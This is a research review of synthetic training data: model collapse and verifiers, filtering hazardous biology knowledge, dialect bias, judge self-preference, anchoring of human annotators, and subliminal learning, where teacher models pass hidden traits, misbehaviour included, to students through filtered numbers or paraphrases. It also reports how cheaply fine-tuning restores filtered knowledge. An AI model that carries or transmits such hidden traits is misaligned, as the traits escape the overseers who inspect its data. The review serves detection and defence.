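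Under the general theorem, the estimate converges to θ_c if the number of accepted examples keeps growing. A stricter verifier speeds up convergence but doesn't change the value reached. If the verifier rejects errors on one side only, the estimate does not converge. For example, if it rejects numbers that are too high but accepts any that are too low, the estimate drifts downwards without limit. A filter that rejects long answers but never short ones could similarly push a model towards ever shorter answers.

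In an experiment with handwritten digits, a generator started with 500 real images. A discriminator, trained on 60,000 real images to tell real digits from generated ones, kept the top 10% of new images for each digit. After 40 rounds, the generator's FID score (a distance between generated and real images) was 21.2, close to the 17.6 of a generator trained on all 60,000. Without the filter, quality fell sharply. When the generator started with all 60,000 images, the filter did not improve it but still prevented this drop in quality.

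A language model with 135 million parameters also got better at summarising news when it was retrained on its own best summaries, which were those that shared the most words with summaries written by people. The model had initially trained on only an eighth of the human-written summaries. The gains levelled off within 15 rounds, while retraining on unfiltered summaries left the score fluctuating around its starting point.

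### When stricter checking makes a model worse

*Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (Sheen and Zhou, 2026) assumes an ideal verifier that compares each generated response with the exact true value and accepts it if the difference is at most δ. Even with this verifier, whose centre is unbiased, a smaller δ can increase the model's error.

The error in a generated response combines the model's own mistake on that question with random noise added by the generator, which has a typical size of σ̃. Sampling temperature plays a similar role in a language model. With little noise, a response passes only when the model was already nearly right, so training on it teaches the model very little. With more noise, a response can pass because the noise happened to cancel the model's mistake, and training on that response helps correct the mistake.

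In full fine-tuning, which updates every parameter, strict checking works well when the noise is larger than the model's typical mistake. The error inherited from the original model is then proportional to (δ/σ̃)⁴, so halving δ cuts it to about a sixteenth. Sampling error, which is proportional to δσ̃/m for m generated responses, also falls. The result requires enough accepted responses, and halving δ roughly halves their number. If the noise is smaller than δ and δ is smaller than the typical mistake, strict checking hardly reduces the inherited error.

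Partial fine-tuning updates only s of the d parameters and freezes the rest, as do methods that use less compute to adapt large models. Mistakes in the frozen parameters then act as extra noise in the accepted examples. A stricter check leaves this noise in place and accepts fewer examples to average it out. When σ̃ is large, the error therefore falls and then rises as δ gets smaller. The best δ for the sampling error is on the order of √((d − s)/n), where n is the number of real examples. In one simulation, with 10 of 20 parameters frozen and n = 2,000, this is about 0.07.

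Sheen and Zhou also tried this on real data, training a model to predict human ratings of how similar two sentences are. Both full and partial fine-tuning did best with an intermediate δ. They note that the human ratings used for checking were noisy, which may have contributed to this result.

When δ is small compared with the noise, each round of full fine-tuning shrinks the original error by a constant factor, down to a floor set by sampling. If the check is loose (large δ), cutting that error by any fixed proportion takes at least on the order of (δ/σ̃)² rounds. Rejection sampling is similarly slow on problems that a model almost never solves.

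### People choosing among outputs

Both verifier analyses hold the generator's noise level fixed, so they can't show a loss of variety. If the generator in the one-dimensional example also re-estimated its variance from the accepted numbers, a verifier with the right centre would keep the mean correct but cut the variance from 1 to 0.29 in a single round.

Ferbach and colleagues studied this loss in 2024 for models trained on the outputs that people prefer. According to *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, they found that the model converges to the outputs with the highest reward, a score that represents people's preferences. Expected reward reaches its maximum, but diversity collapses. They analysed whole distributions instead of finite samples, so the sampling error that shrinks the bell curve doesn't cause this collapse.

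A hypothetical example shows how quickly a mild preference can nearly eliminate a style. A model writes in two styles, A and B, equally often. In each round it produces pairs of texts, a person picks one from each pair, and the next model reproduces the styles in exactly the proportions picked. When a pair contains both styles, people choose A 60% of the time and B 40%. If p is the share of A, the next share is p² + 2p(1 − p) × 0.6. A's share rises from 50% to 55% in one round, 89% in ten and nearly 99% in twenty.

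Mixing in original data helps here too. If 10% of each training set is original text, split equally between styles A and B, the share of A stops rising at about 79%. B remains at about 21%, less than half its original share.

Diversity can also shrink without anyone expressing a preference. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) analyses organisations that have little data of their own and judge generated examples against it. Their filters reject valid examples that don't resemble the local data, and repeated selection steadily reduces diversity. For instance, a hospital that sees few children might reject realistic paediatric records because they look unusual.

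### What a reviewer has to add

If the verifier in the one-dimensional example always centres its interval on the generator's current estimate, it does not pull that estimate back towards the truth. It rejects about a third of the numbers, but equally many on each side, so the accepted numbers still average out to the generator's estimate. Errors build up from round to round, though more slowly than without the filter.

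An anchored reviewer falls between this case and an independent reviewer. If a reviewer's centre is a weighted average of the generator's estimate (90%) and the reviewer's own judgment (10%), each round closes about 7% of the gap to that judgment, compared with 71% for an independent reviewer.

The data-processing inequality is a theorem of information theory that processing data can't add information about their source. So if a reviewer's decisions depend only on the generated items, what the generator has already learned, and chance, the accepted data can't contain more information about the world than the generator had. Such a reviewer might slow the loss of information but can't restore a lost fact. Therefore, when each round replaces the old data with a limited new sample, a reviewer can stop collapse only by adding information that the generator lacks.

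A reviewer who solves the soda problem and gets 14 adds such information. A reviewer who only checks that the solution for 11 reads well and has correct sums adds very little, since the generator already writes fluently and adds correctly. A program that runs code, a person who knows the subject, or a model trained on other data can also add information. One such model is the discriminator trained on 60,000 digits. It still had the information that later generators would otherwise have lost, so it could prevent collapse even when the first generator had been trained on the same images.

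A yes-or-no decision can convey at most one bit of information, however, and a reviewer who accepts 98% of items conveys at most 0.14 bits per item on average. Writing the correct answer can convey far more.

Outside review isn't the only defence, since keeping the original data can bound the error without a reviewer. Sheen and Zhou also cite a 2026 paper by Fu and colleagues titled *Self-verification provably prevents model collapse in recursive synthetic training*. The inequality is compatible with the claim in that title, because a model might use its own checks to retain what it knows, but it rules out learning new facts about the world from those checks.

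### Where real pipelines depart from the theory

Complete replacement is the least realistic assumption. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that Meta's training sets grew from 1.4 trillion tokens for Llama 1 to 15 trillion for Llama 3, and argue that developers don't delete all their data after training each model. A little under half of the K2 team's pre-training data was generated.

Accumulation isn't a perfect description either, because developers train only on the stored data that their filters select. If a quality classifier gives higher scores to the style of generated text, human-written pages can drop out of the training set even though they are still stored. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz found that some pages score much higher after a model rewrites them, which makes this a practical concern. The accumulation theorem also leaves out the new human writing that keeps arriving, which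 should help.

In the theory, each model usually learns from its direct predecessor, but developers often train on the output of a stronger model from another organisation. That output can give the new model information that the predecessor never had. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) departs further from the theory's setup. It accumulates data, uses a strong model to write the answers and restarts every round from the same base model, so errors in the fine-tuned weights don't pass directly to the next round. The strong model's mistakes can still enter every round, though, and many developers rely on the same few generators.

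Some departures from the bell-curve model make the results worse. The model samples faithfully from what it has learned, but developers often lower the sampling temperature to favour likely outputs. In the story experiments by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, the error rose faster at a temperature of 0.3 than at 1.0 when newly generated data replaced the earlier data.

The verifier theorems also assume one true set of parameters. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* acknowledges that natural language may have no single true model, and that its measure of error combines qualities that can conflict, such as accuracy and diversity. It also assumes that the verifier's centre is fixed, but developers regularly replace their judge models and train new classifiers on labels from recent language models. If those models learned from the same generated text as the generator, the verifier's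 centre moves with the generator's errors, and the verifier can no longer correct them.

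## Experiments on what filters remove and what they let through

The theorems take a filter's bias as given. For real filters, researchers have to measure it.

### Keeping hazardous knowledge out

Filters work well for keeping a model from learning a particular body of facts. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Deep Ignorance* with biology that could help someone make a weapon. They were mainly concerned with open-weight models, because a developer can't monitor or recall a model once people have downloaded it.

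One study trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering. A language model first extracted key terms from 24,453 specialist documents, and a program then flagged every training document that contained at least two of those terms. This flagged about 8% of the pre-training documents. The strict version of the filter removed everything flagged. In a milder version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents from the last 50 billion tokens of training and cleared nearly half.

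The main test was a set of multiple-choice questions on related but harmless knowledge. The set is seriously flawed, because always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46%, compared with 25% for guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the 405 of its 1,273 questions that three other models had all answered correctly from the options alone. On the rest, the unfiltered model scored 43.2%, the strictly filtered model 34.7% and the mildly filtered one 33.9%, so each filter removed about half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing.

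When the models had to rate each answer without seeing the others, the filtered models did no better than chance. Some of their remaining advantage was therefore probably skill at multiple-choice tests. Filtering hardly reduced general ability. The mildly filtered model scored one point lower than the unfiltered model on MMLU and slightly higher on three other tests.

Keeping the knowledge out is harder after release, because anyone with the model's parameters can fine-tune it on the missing material. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of such training on 305 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after pre-training. But Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that such a run costs less than $100 if the attacker already has suitable text.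 O'Brien and colleagues expect collecting that text to be the bigger obstacle. They also found that a filtered model could still use hazardous information given in the prompt.

Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn from protein sequences instead of words. This made the models worse at predicting viral proteins, and the drop was greater in larger models, while performance on other proteins barely changed. Fine-tuning on the removed sequences restored the ability for no more than about $80, even in the largest model.

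Later work has tried to make filtering more precise and harder to undo. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and filtered single tokens instead of whole documents. Such a filter could, for example, remove the medical phrases from a report on a footballer's injury and keep the description of the match. An unfiltered model could predict medical text as well as their largest token-filtered model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, with only about 1/7,000 of the computing power. For document filtering, the figure was about 1/30. This measure somewhat overstates the effect of token filtering, which acts directly on the model's training to predict those tokens, but the token-filtered model also scored around chance on two medical exams.

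Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, alternated ordinary training with steps that made the model worse at predicting the unwanted text. At 1 billion parameters, restoring the medical knowledge then took over 20 times as many fine-tuning tokens as after filtering alone.

O'Brien and colleagues also had a Claude model rewrite the specialist documents to contain false information, then mixed the results into the training data. This gave no clear benefit over filtering, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions. The researchers suspect that the false documents still taught the models enough about the subject to guess better.

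Filtering seems to work less well on behaviour than on facts. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another group had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text. Compared with unfiltered models, these were only slightly harder to fine-tune into complying with harmful requests, and a few examples in the prompt misled them more easily. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise concludes that filtering seems more effective for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. This may be because precise facts come from a small number of documents, while a model can pick up a way of responding from almost any text.

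Researchers also disagree about whether knowing less about a hazardous subject makes a model safer to talk to. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) keeps hazardous sentences in the training text but puts a special marker before them, and reports that models refuse more precisely when they retain more knowledge of the hazardous subject. Rathi and Radford found that their token-filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did. The two projects differed in subject and method, so both results could be right.

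### Dialects and smaller languages

A filter can also remove text that nobody meant to exclude. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) studied African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammatical rules, such as using "be" to mark a habit ("He be driving"). They ran 16 language, toxicity and quality filters over equal numbers of web texts that a classifier had labelled as African American Language or White Mainstream English. Thirteen of the filters were more likely to remove the African American Language texts.

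Counts for whole datasets also show that filtering disproportionately removes documents with the African American label. A list of banned words removed about 8% of all documents from the web dataset C4, but 37% of those with this label. About 3 in 10,000 documents in FineWeb had the label, compared with fewer than 1 in 100,000 in its educational subset.

The classifier's dialect labels are unreliable, though. When native speakers checked a sample from C4, they found features of the dialect in 45% of the texts the classifier gave a probability of 50% to 60%, but in only 23% of those above 90%. Many of the texts without these features were lists of search terms or artists' names. The comparison of filters used texts with a probability of at least 80%, so part of the difference may come from filters correctly rejecting junk. Deas and colleagues also tested the filters on transcripts of real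 African American conversations, but had no matching conversations in mainstream English. The direction of the bias is believable, especially for banned words, but its size is uncertain.

Removing less text wouldn't be enough to represent the dialect well. Of the texts with dialect features that passed C4's word list, the annotators thought 51% were probably not written by native speakers. Some came from companies imitating the dialect in advertising.

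Quality filters also respond to presentation. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had a model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to preserve the information. Depending on the classifier, 5% to 7% of the rewrites passed a cut-off that the originals had failed. The average score rose in all 26 subject areas they examined. If the rewrites did preserve the content, these filters would reject a useful page partly because its author wrote informally.

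*Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* notes that many languages lack enough good text to train their own filter. Developers can instead adapt an English one. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) reports that these adapted filters match multilingual ones without favouring English, but that scores shift for languages outside the training data.

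A shift in scores can greatly change how many pages a filter keeps when the cut-off is fixed. Suppose the scores in one language follow a bell curve with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and the filter keeps pages that score above 3, which is 16% of them. If equally good pages in another language score half a point lower, the filter keeps only 7%. A developer could avoid this by setting the cut-off separately for each language.

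### Judges that favour their relatives

Judge models have a related bias towards familiar writing. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, used older open models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families. The models answered 194 prompts, and a judge from each family compared the answers for all six pairings of families in both orders, giving 9,312 judgments. Each judge was a different model from the one that wrote its family's answers.

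Comparing a judge's support for its own family's answers with its support for other families' answers is a misleading measure of favouritism, because it ignores differences in quality. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0% of the available support and other families' answers an average of 46.0%. The Yi judge gave Yi's answers 49.7% and the others 50.1%. These figures make the Qwen judge look biased and the Yi judge look fair, but Qwen's answers were better.

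The proper comparison is between different judges of the same answers. The other three judges gave Qwen's answers 54.4% and Yi's 42.1%, so the Qwen and Yi judges each favoured answers from their own family by 7.6 points. Across the four families, this bias ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points. It remained when Awuni and colleagues accounted for which answer people had preferred.

Familiarity seems to explain much of the effect. On average, a judge gave each token of an answer from its own model family about twice the probability it gave to tokens from other families. Adjusting for this difference reduced the estimated effect by 61%, but the correlation can't prove that familiarity is the cause.

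*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) supports the same explanation. Ten models judged selections from a shared list of story constraints, which have no writing style. Self-preference disappeared when the judges didn't know who had made a selection, and came back when the researchers added labels. A judge then raised its score for selections labelled as its own and lowered it for those labelled as another's, regardless of who had made them.

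With written answers, however, removing the labels isn't enough. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that every judge of medical answers ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, and that hiding the models' names addressed only about 8% of this bias. Hiding the name leaves the model's style in the answer. Using a judge from another model family, as the K2 team requires in one of its pipelines, is a better precaution.

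A bias of 7 points would change the result in roughly 7 of every 100 comparisons, enough to tilt a large preference dataset towards one model family's style. Answer order affected Awuni and colleagues' judges even more: swapping the two answers changed the winner in 55% of pairs. A pipeline that shows each pair only once may therefore be recording position more than quality.

### How a preference passes through numbers

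Dialect, style and family are at least visible in the text. Subliminal learning passes a trait from one model to another through data that say nothing about the trait. Cloud and colleagues described it in 2025 and published the work in *Nature* in 2026. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the procedure:

1. A researcher instructs a model, the teacher, to love a certain animal and think about it all the time.
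2. The teacher continues sequences of random three-digit numbers.
3. A format filter discards every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. The researcher fine-tunes a student, usually a fresh copy of the same model, on the remaining answers. The student never sees the instruction about the animal.
5. The researcher asks the student for its favourite animal.

*You Didn't Have to Say it like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that in the best-known case, the students of a teacher model that favoured owls chose owls 48 percentage points more often than before. Cloud and colleagues also trained teacher models to misbehave, and the student models picked up the misbehaviour from numbers, even after the researchers had removed those with negative associations.

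Some algebra shows how this is possible. Suppose the teacher acquired its trait through a small change Δ to the parameters it shares with the student. On a prompt about numbers, this changes the teacher's output by about JΔ, where J is a matrix that describes how the output responds to each parameter. If the student learns to match that output by minimising the squared error, its first training step is ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the step size. The dot product of this step with Δ is η‖JΔ‖², which can't be negative. The step therefore never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the prompt is about, and usually moves it a little closer, so the student can pick up the trait as well as the numbers.

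Cloud and colleagues proved a more general version of this result. Their theorem requires the teacher and student to start from the same parameters, since another model may use its parameters quite differently. As Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) note in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, transfer in Cloud and colleagues' experiments required a student with the same base model as the teacher or one that behaved very similarly. The theorem covers only one small training step, and it doesn't establish whether the student will change enough to show a preference.

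### Strict filters and faithful paraphrases

Training data rarely consist of random numbers, so Gisler and colleagues tested ordinary sentences. They instructed GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to love a particular animal, then had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects such as software updates and microscopes. A judge model scored how faithful each paraphrase was, and the researchers discarded any that scored 0.95 or less out of 1. They also removed paraphrases containing words related to the animal. A second judge rejected only about 2% of a sample of the accepted paraphrases.

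The researchers then fine-tuned another copy of the model on 10,000 of the paraphrases. For comparison, they fine-tuned a copy on paraphrases from a teacher with no favourite animal. They also repeated the experiment with sentences that insulted the animal, for example by describing dolphins as vicious bullies. The table gives the difference between the two students in how often they named the animal as their favourite:

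| Teacher's favourite | Unrelated sentences | Hostile sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | +19.1 points | +18.1 points |
| Eagle | +11.1 points | +12.8 points |
| Owl | +3.6 points (not significant) | not tested |
| Elephant | +2.6 points | not tested |
| Wolf | +2.1 points | not tested |

A student trained on thousands of faithful paraphrases of sentences hostile to dolphins developed a stronger preference for dolphins. Repetition of the word "dolphin" doesn't explain this, because the neutral teacher's paraphrases of the same sentences had no significant effect. The second judge found softened insults in no more than 0.3% of the accepted paraphrases.

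Only two of the five animals showed a large effect, and no person checked the paraphrases systematically. But even when the effect on one trait is small, much else may have passed between the models. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, tracked 30 possible answers at a time and found that a teacher whose favourite colour was emerald could raise the student's probability of answering "green" by more than its probability of answering "emerald". In 75% of 900 tests, some other answer gained more than the teacher's own. A researcher who checks only for the teacher's trait could easily miss these changes.

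### Tracing the trait back to the data

An example's effect on the model might reveal a problem that its content doesn't. Data attribution scores each training example by its estimated contribution to a particular behaviour. In the simplest version, a researcher computes the gradient for the example (the direction in which training on it would move the parameters) and the gradient for the answer "dog" to a question about favourite animals. If the two point the same way, training on the example makes "dog" more likely. A filter can then remove the examples with the highest scores.

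In *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) tried three such methods on three open models with three animals each. The best method, EK-FAC, also adjusts for how sensitive the model is to changes in each direction. With one Qwen model and the target "dog", training on its top-scoring 10% of tokens gave the full effect, and removing its top-scoring examples sharply reduced the effect. The scores were much less useful for "elephant" in the same model, and scores for whole examples were nearly useless on one of the other models. Weckbecker and colleagues found no consistent explanation for the differences.

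Filtering single tokens generally worked better than filtering whole examples, which suggests that the signal is in a few tokens scattered through many examples. The strongest method overall was to find divergence tokens, the places where teachers with different favourite animals would have written different numbers. This method requires several comparison teachers, and attribution requires a question about the suspected trait, so neither helps much against a trait nobody has thought of.

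### The objection about low-rank training

Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning is an artifact of LoRA, a popular fine-tuning method that takes little compute. LoRA freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and adds a learned correction to it, giving W = W₀ + (α/r)BA. B and A are narrow matrices, r is their rank, and α controls the strength of the correction. For a matrix with 4,000 rows and columns, a rank-8 correction has 64,000 trainable numbers instead of 16 million.

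In experiments on open models, the effect rose and then fell as the rank increased. A preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64, and the effect disappeared with full fine-tuning. It also depended heavily on the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. One student named the wolf in 50% of its answers when it had the same system prompt as in training, but in 13% without a system prompt. The original model did so in about 9%.

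These results narrow the claim a good deal, but I don't think they make the effect unimportant. Developers use low-rank fine-tuning widely, so a trait that passes only this way can still reach deployed models. Vo and colleagues cite work by Blank and colleagues, who also found the effect reliably only with low-rank training but see the low rank as part of the mechanism. Cloud and colleagues' theorem doesn't depend on low rank, though it doesn't guarantee a visible trait. The paraphrase experiments can't show whether the effect requires low-rank training, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its service fine-tunes models.

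Some evidence also suggests that a model can have a trait without showing it. Vo and colleagues gave a Qwen model a preference for owls and measured how far its students' internal activity had moved towards the teacher's. Without the usual system prompt, students at the end of the experiment never mentioned owls, but their activity was still shifted towards the teacher's on every test prompt. When the researchers added one such student's shift to the original model, that model began to mention owls even without the system prompt.

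The risk seems greatest when a developer uses low-rank fine-tuning to train a model on the output of a copy of itself. There is much less evidence about pre-training on text from another organisation's model, which is how the K2 team used most of its generated data. Vo and colleagues do cite one study in which natural-language text carried a trait between different architectures.

### Ten rounds of transfer

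Vo and colleagues tested whether a trait that survives one round of training grows, fades or persists over ten. In each round, they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the base model on number sequences from the previous model. The first teacher mentioned owls in every test answer, while the base model mentioned them in none of 300. The students' rate was 55.6% after one round and 21.1% after ten, an average relative drop of about 10% per round after the first.

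These figures probably overstate how well a typical trait lasts, because the researchers chose two of the three starting teachers for how many of their answers passed the format filter. In a further chain, the teacher answered mostly in words, so the filter left very little training data and the trait died out. Vo and colleagues also cite Roe and colleagues, who repeated training with seven traits in ordinary text. Those traits mostly decayed or held steady, and in the rare runs where one grew stronger, the model's writing got worse. Neither result suggests that hidden traits routinely build up, but a trait that nobody chose still lasts for several generations of models if it declines slowly.

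### Why a reader would miss it

A person reviewing the dolphin paraphrases would have the same difficulty as the judge models. Each paraphrase is faithful, so the reviewer would be right to approve it. The signal lies in slight differences in how often the teacher uses one wording rather than another.

Suppose a neutral teacher uses a certain phrase in 10% of its paraphrases and a dolphin-loving one uses it in 12%. In 200 paraphrases from each, the phrase would appear on average 20 times for the first teacher and 24 times for the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In 10,000 paraphrases from each, the averages would be 1,000 and 1,200, a difference far too large to be likely by chance. A student trained on all 10,000 can learn from the difference. To detect it, a reader would need to know which phrase to count and have the neutral teacher's text for comparison.

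Real differences may not involve any recognisable phrase. Gisler and colleagues looked for words that were more common in the dolphin-loving teacher's paraphrases. One candidate was "wave", which that teacher used five times and the neutral teacher used once. Each use fitted its sentence, as in a description of a sound wave, so more careful reading wouldn't have helped.

### Records of origin and tests of the generator

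Gisler and colleagues suggest tracking where data came from and testing the generator directly. A useful provenance record would include the generator's exact version and base model, its system prompt, and the filters applied to its output. A developer could then see in advance that a student shares its teacher's base model, the riskiest case in these experiments. If someone later finds a fault in a generator, the developer could also use the record to identify which datasets and models to check. But the record can't reveal the fault itself, and it is hard to compile for web text because model-written pages often have no label.

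Testing the generator is more likely to reveal a trait than inspecting its data, because the generator often shows the trait much more openly. The owl-loving teacher mentioned owls in every answer to questions about animals, while the filtered training data it generated contained only numbers. The tests should use the same system prompt as the data generation, since a trait can vanish under another prompt. They should also cover related traits, given Zhao and Zhong's results with emerald and green.

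In *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) try to avoid the need for someone to think of the right question. They have one teacher generate datasets for several tasks, fine-tune a copy of the same base model on each, and compare the parameter changes. A hidden trait should affect every copy by about the same amount, while useful skills should vary from task to task.

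Their method divides the average change in each direction by its variance across the datasets (more precisely, it multiplies the average change by the inverse of the covariance matrix). In an invented example with three datasets, a trait contributes 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 to the parameter changes, and a skill contributes 2, 5 and 8. The skill has a larger average than the trait, 5 compared with 1, but its variance is 6 and the trait's is about 0.007. After the division, the trait scores 150 and the skill about 0.8.

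The researchers can then exaggerate the top-scoring direction in a model and see what changes. In tests with a Qwen model, this revealed the teacher's favourite animal, which the altered model brought up in unrelated conversations. Removing the direction suppressed the preference with almost no loss of skill. But the method always returns a direction, even when the teacher has no hidden trait, so a person has to examine the altered model's output and decide whether it shows a trait or just a skill that all the tasks share.

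## Experiments on people who review machine suggestions

A reader would have found nothing to correct in the dolphin paraphrases, because each one was faithful. Most human review deals with visible faults, such as a label that doesn't fit its text or a figure from the wrong row of a table. Several recent experiments have measured how many of these faults people catch and how much seeing a suggestion changes their decisions.

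### The same excerpts, with and without suggestions

The experiment with 410 annotators in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, by Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), mainly used 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about health and vaccination during the COVID-19 pandemic. Annotators marked which of 20 themes each excerpt contained, such as the influence of family and friends on a health decision. In each condition, five people labelled each excerpt, and each person worked in only one condition.

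One group saw no suggestions. A second saw GPT-4's labels in a line of text headed "Suggested tags", and a third saw the same line with a note that the tags came from AI. A fourth group saw GPT-4's choices already highlighted on the screen. The researchers also repeated the plain-text version with a Llama model's suggestions, and with conversations from Boston.

If A is the set of labels that GPT-4 gave an excerpt and H is the set that enough annotators gave it, the overlap is |A ∩ H| / |A|, the share of GPT-4's labels that people also chose. Averaged over the New York excerpts, it came out as follows:

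| Annotators who had to choose a label | No suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81% to 87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56% to 65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28% to 38% |

The ranges cover the three ways of showing suggestions. Highlighting produced the most unanimous labels, and telling people that the tags came from AI did not noticeably deter them.

The suggestions also changed how the speakers' motives appeared to rank. Without suggestions, a majority of annotators found the theme "Basing decisions on data" in 4 excerpts, which made it the rarest of three personal motives for vaccination. With text suggestions, a majority found it in 19, and it tied for second. A health department planning a campaign could draw quite different conclusions from the two sets of labels.

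Annotators took longer with model suggestions. They averaged 54 seconds per excerpt without suggestions, 66 to 79 seconds with GPT-4's and 91 seconds with Llama's. The assisted groups also had to rate the suggestions, which may explain the extra time. They felt more confident in their answers than the unassisted group, but they did no better or worse on check questions with nearly undisputed answers.

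### Why the model's score went up

Schroeder and colleagues then scored GPT-4 against the majority labels. Its average F1 score was .47 against the labels of people who had worked alone and .79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions, although its output was the same in both tests. Llama's score also rose, from .44 to .79.

The second test is circular because it scores the model against answers the model helped write. Suppose people working alone would agree with a fraction p of a model's suggestions, while reviewers accept a fraction a without forming a judgment and judge the rest as they would alone. Measured agreement is then a + (1 − a)p. With p = 40% and a = 70%, it is 82%. A far worse model, with p = 10%, would still reach 73%. The score depends mostly on how readily reviewers accept suggestions, so a developer who reads it as accuracy could not tell a mediocre model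 from a very bad one.

Using a second model's suggestions would only partly solve this. Schroeder and colleagues scored Llama's labels against GPT-4's and got .62, so the two models' labels resembled each other more than either set resembled the unassisted annotators' labels. An answer key made by people who had reviewed Llama's suggestions would probably still favour GPT-4.

Annotator agreement rises for a similar reason, as Berzak and colleagues suspected in their work on grammatical labels. Let q be the rate at which two people agree when they both work alone. If each accepts a share a of the suggestions without checking them, they agree at a rate of a² + 2a(1 − a)p + (1 − a)²q. The first term covers items where both accept the suggestion unchecked, the second covers items where only one does and the other reaches the same answer independently, with probability p, and the third covers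 items that both judge for themselves. With q = 60%, p = 30% and a = 70%, agreement is 67%. The 7-point increase comes from accepting suggestions that people working alone would usually have rejected.

Some of the shift towards GPT-4's labels could be an improvement. The themes are open to interpretation, the annotators agreed only weakly to moderately when they worked alone, and people who label hundreds of items overlook things. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project on inferring facts about speakers from what they say, compared routine human labels with labels that annotators later reconsidered. For eight of nine attributes, more than 90% of the routine labels were right, but the annotators had often missed about half of the cases. A model inferred, for instance, that an Italian speaker who complained that a dish didn't look vegetarian was probably a vegetarian. The comparison covers only items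 on which people and the model disagreed, so it exaggerates how much people miss in general. This project shows annotators the model's answer only after they have recorded their own.

When reviewers see a model's answer before giving their own, people who use the resulting dataset can't tell whether the model's influence made the answers better or worse. *ROBoto2* (2025) is a system and dataset for judging the risk of bias in clinical trials, in which experts could see and change everything the model produced. Its developers can count the changes, but they acknowledge that they can't rule out the model's influence on the answers experts left unchanged, and they leave measuring it to future work.

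### Experts, and experts with a warning

Crowdworkers who know little about a subject might rely on suggestions more than specialists would. For *The LLM Effect*, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) had four specialists in international policy analyse long interviews about AI policy in India.

The specialists first drew up lists of topics. The two who worked alone settled on 27, while the two who started with GPT-4's list of 22 settled on 12, mostly merging or deleting the model's topics instead of adding their own. All four then agreed on a final list of 20, including five topics that the model had missed. One of the five, policing and surveillance, took up only 6% to 7% of the interviews, but the specialists firmly defended its place on the list.

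They then assigned the 20 topics to paragraphs in four other interviews. Each specialist labelled one interview alone and another with GPT-4's labels on the screen, so every interview had one set of labels made with GPT-4's labels visible and one made without them. Choi and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance: κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement). Two people who agree on 80% of items when chance would give 50% have a κ of 0.6.

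The average κ between a specialist and GPT-4 was 0.44 without suggestions and 0.72 with them, and it was higher with suggestions for all four interviews. GPT-4's apparent precision rose from 44% against the unassisted labels to 71% against the assisted ones, and its apparent recall rose from 58% to 80%.

The specialists did get faster, from 96 words a minute to 225, excluding one who was interrupted. The study is very small. Only four people made all the judgments, but the significance test treats the roughly 176 paragraphs per condition as independent. A different person produced each set of labels for an interview, so every comparison also reflects personal habits. Still, the effect is in the same direction as in the much larger experiment with crowdworkers, and expertise clearly didn't keep the suggestions from influencing these four.

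In a follow-up, *Costs and Benefits of AI-Enabled Topic Modeling in P-20 Research*, Akter, Hunter and colleagues (2025) tested whether telling people about anchoring helps. Six analysts labelled topics in school improvement plans from Missouri, working alone, with a model's suggestions, or with suggestions and an instruction to be sceptical of them because of anchoring.

| Condition | Agreement with the model | Agreement between analysts (κ) |
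|---|---|---|
| Alone | 54.6% | 0.57 |
| With suggestions | 73.4% | 0.71 |
| With suggestions and a warning | 71.4% | 0.69 |

The warning removed about 2 of the 19 points that the suggestions had added. According to Akter and colleagues, the analysts went through the three conditions in this order, so practice may also have affected the results. But practice doesn't obviously explain why analysts stayed so close to the model after being warned.

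More reassuringly, analysts in the same study found each of the 13 topics about equally often in all three conditions, with no statistically significant differences. But the study covered only 12 plans, so it could have missed small or moderate shifts. The totals can also stay the same while individual labels change, since an analyst may accept a suggested topic in one paragraph and overlook the same topic in another. A classifier learns from the individual labels, so these changes could affect it even if the totals are stable.

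Akter and colleagues also found no significant time saving from suggestions. Analysts took about 384 seconds per plan when working alone and almost exactly as long with suggestions. Only the smallest of these three experiments showed a clear gain in speed, which is usually the main reason to have people correct a model's labels.

### Errors in emissions figures

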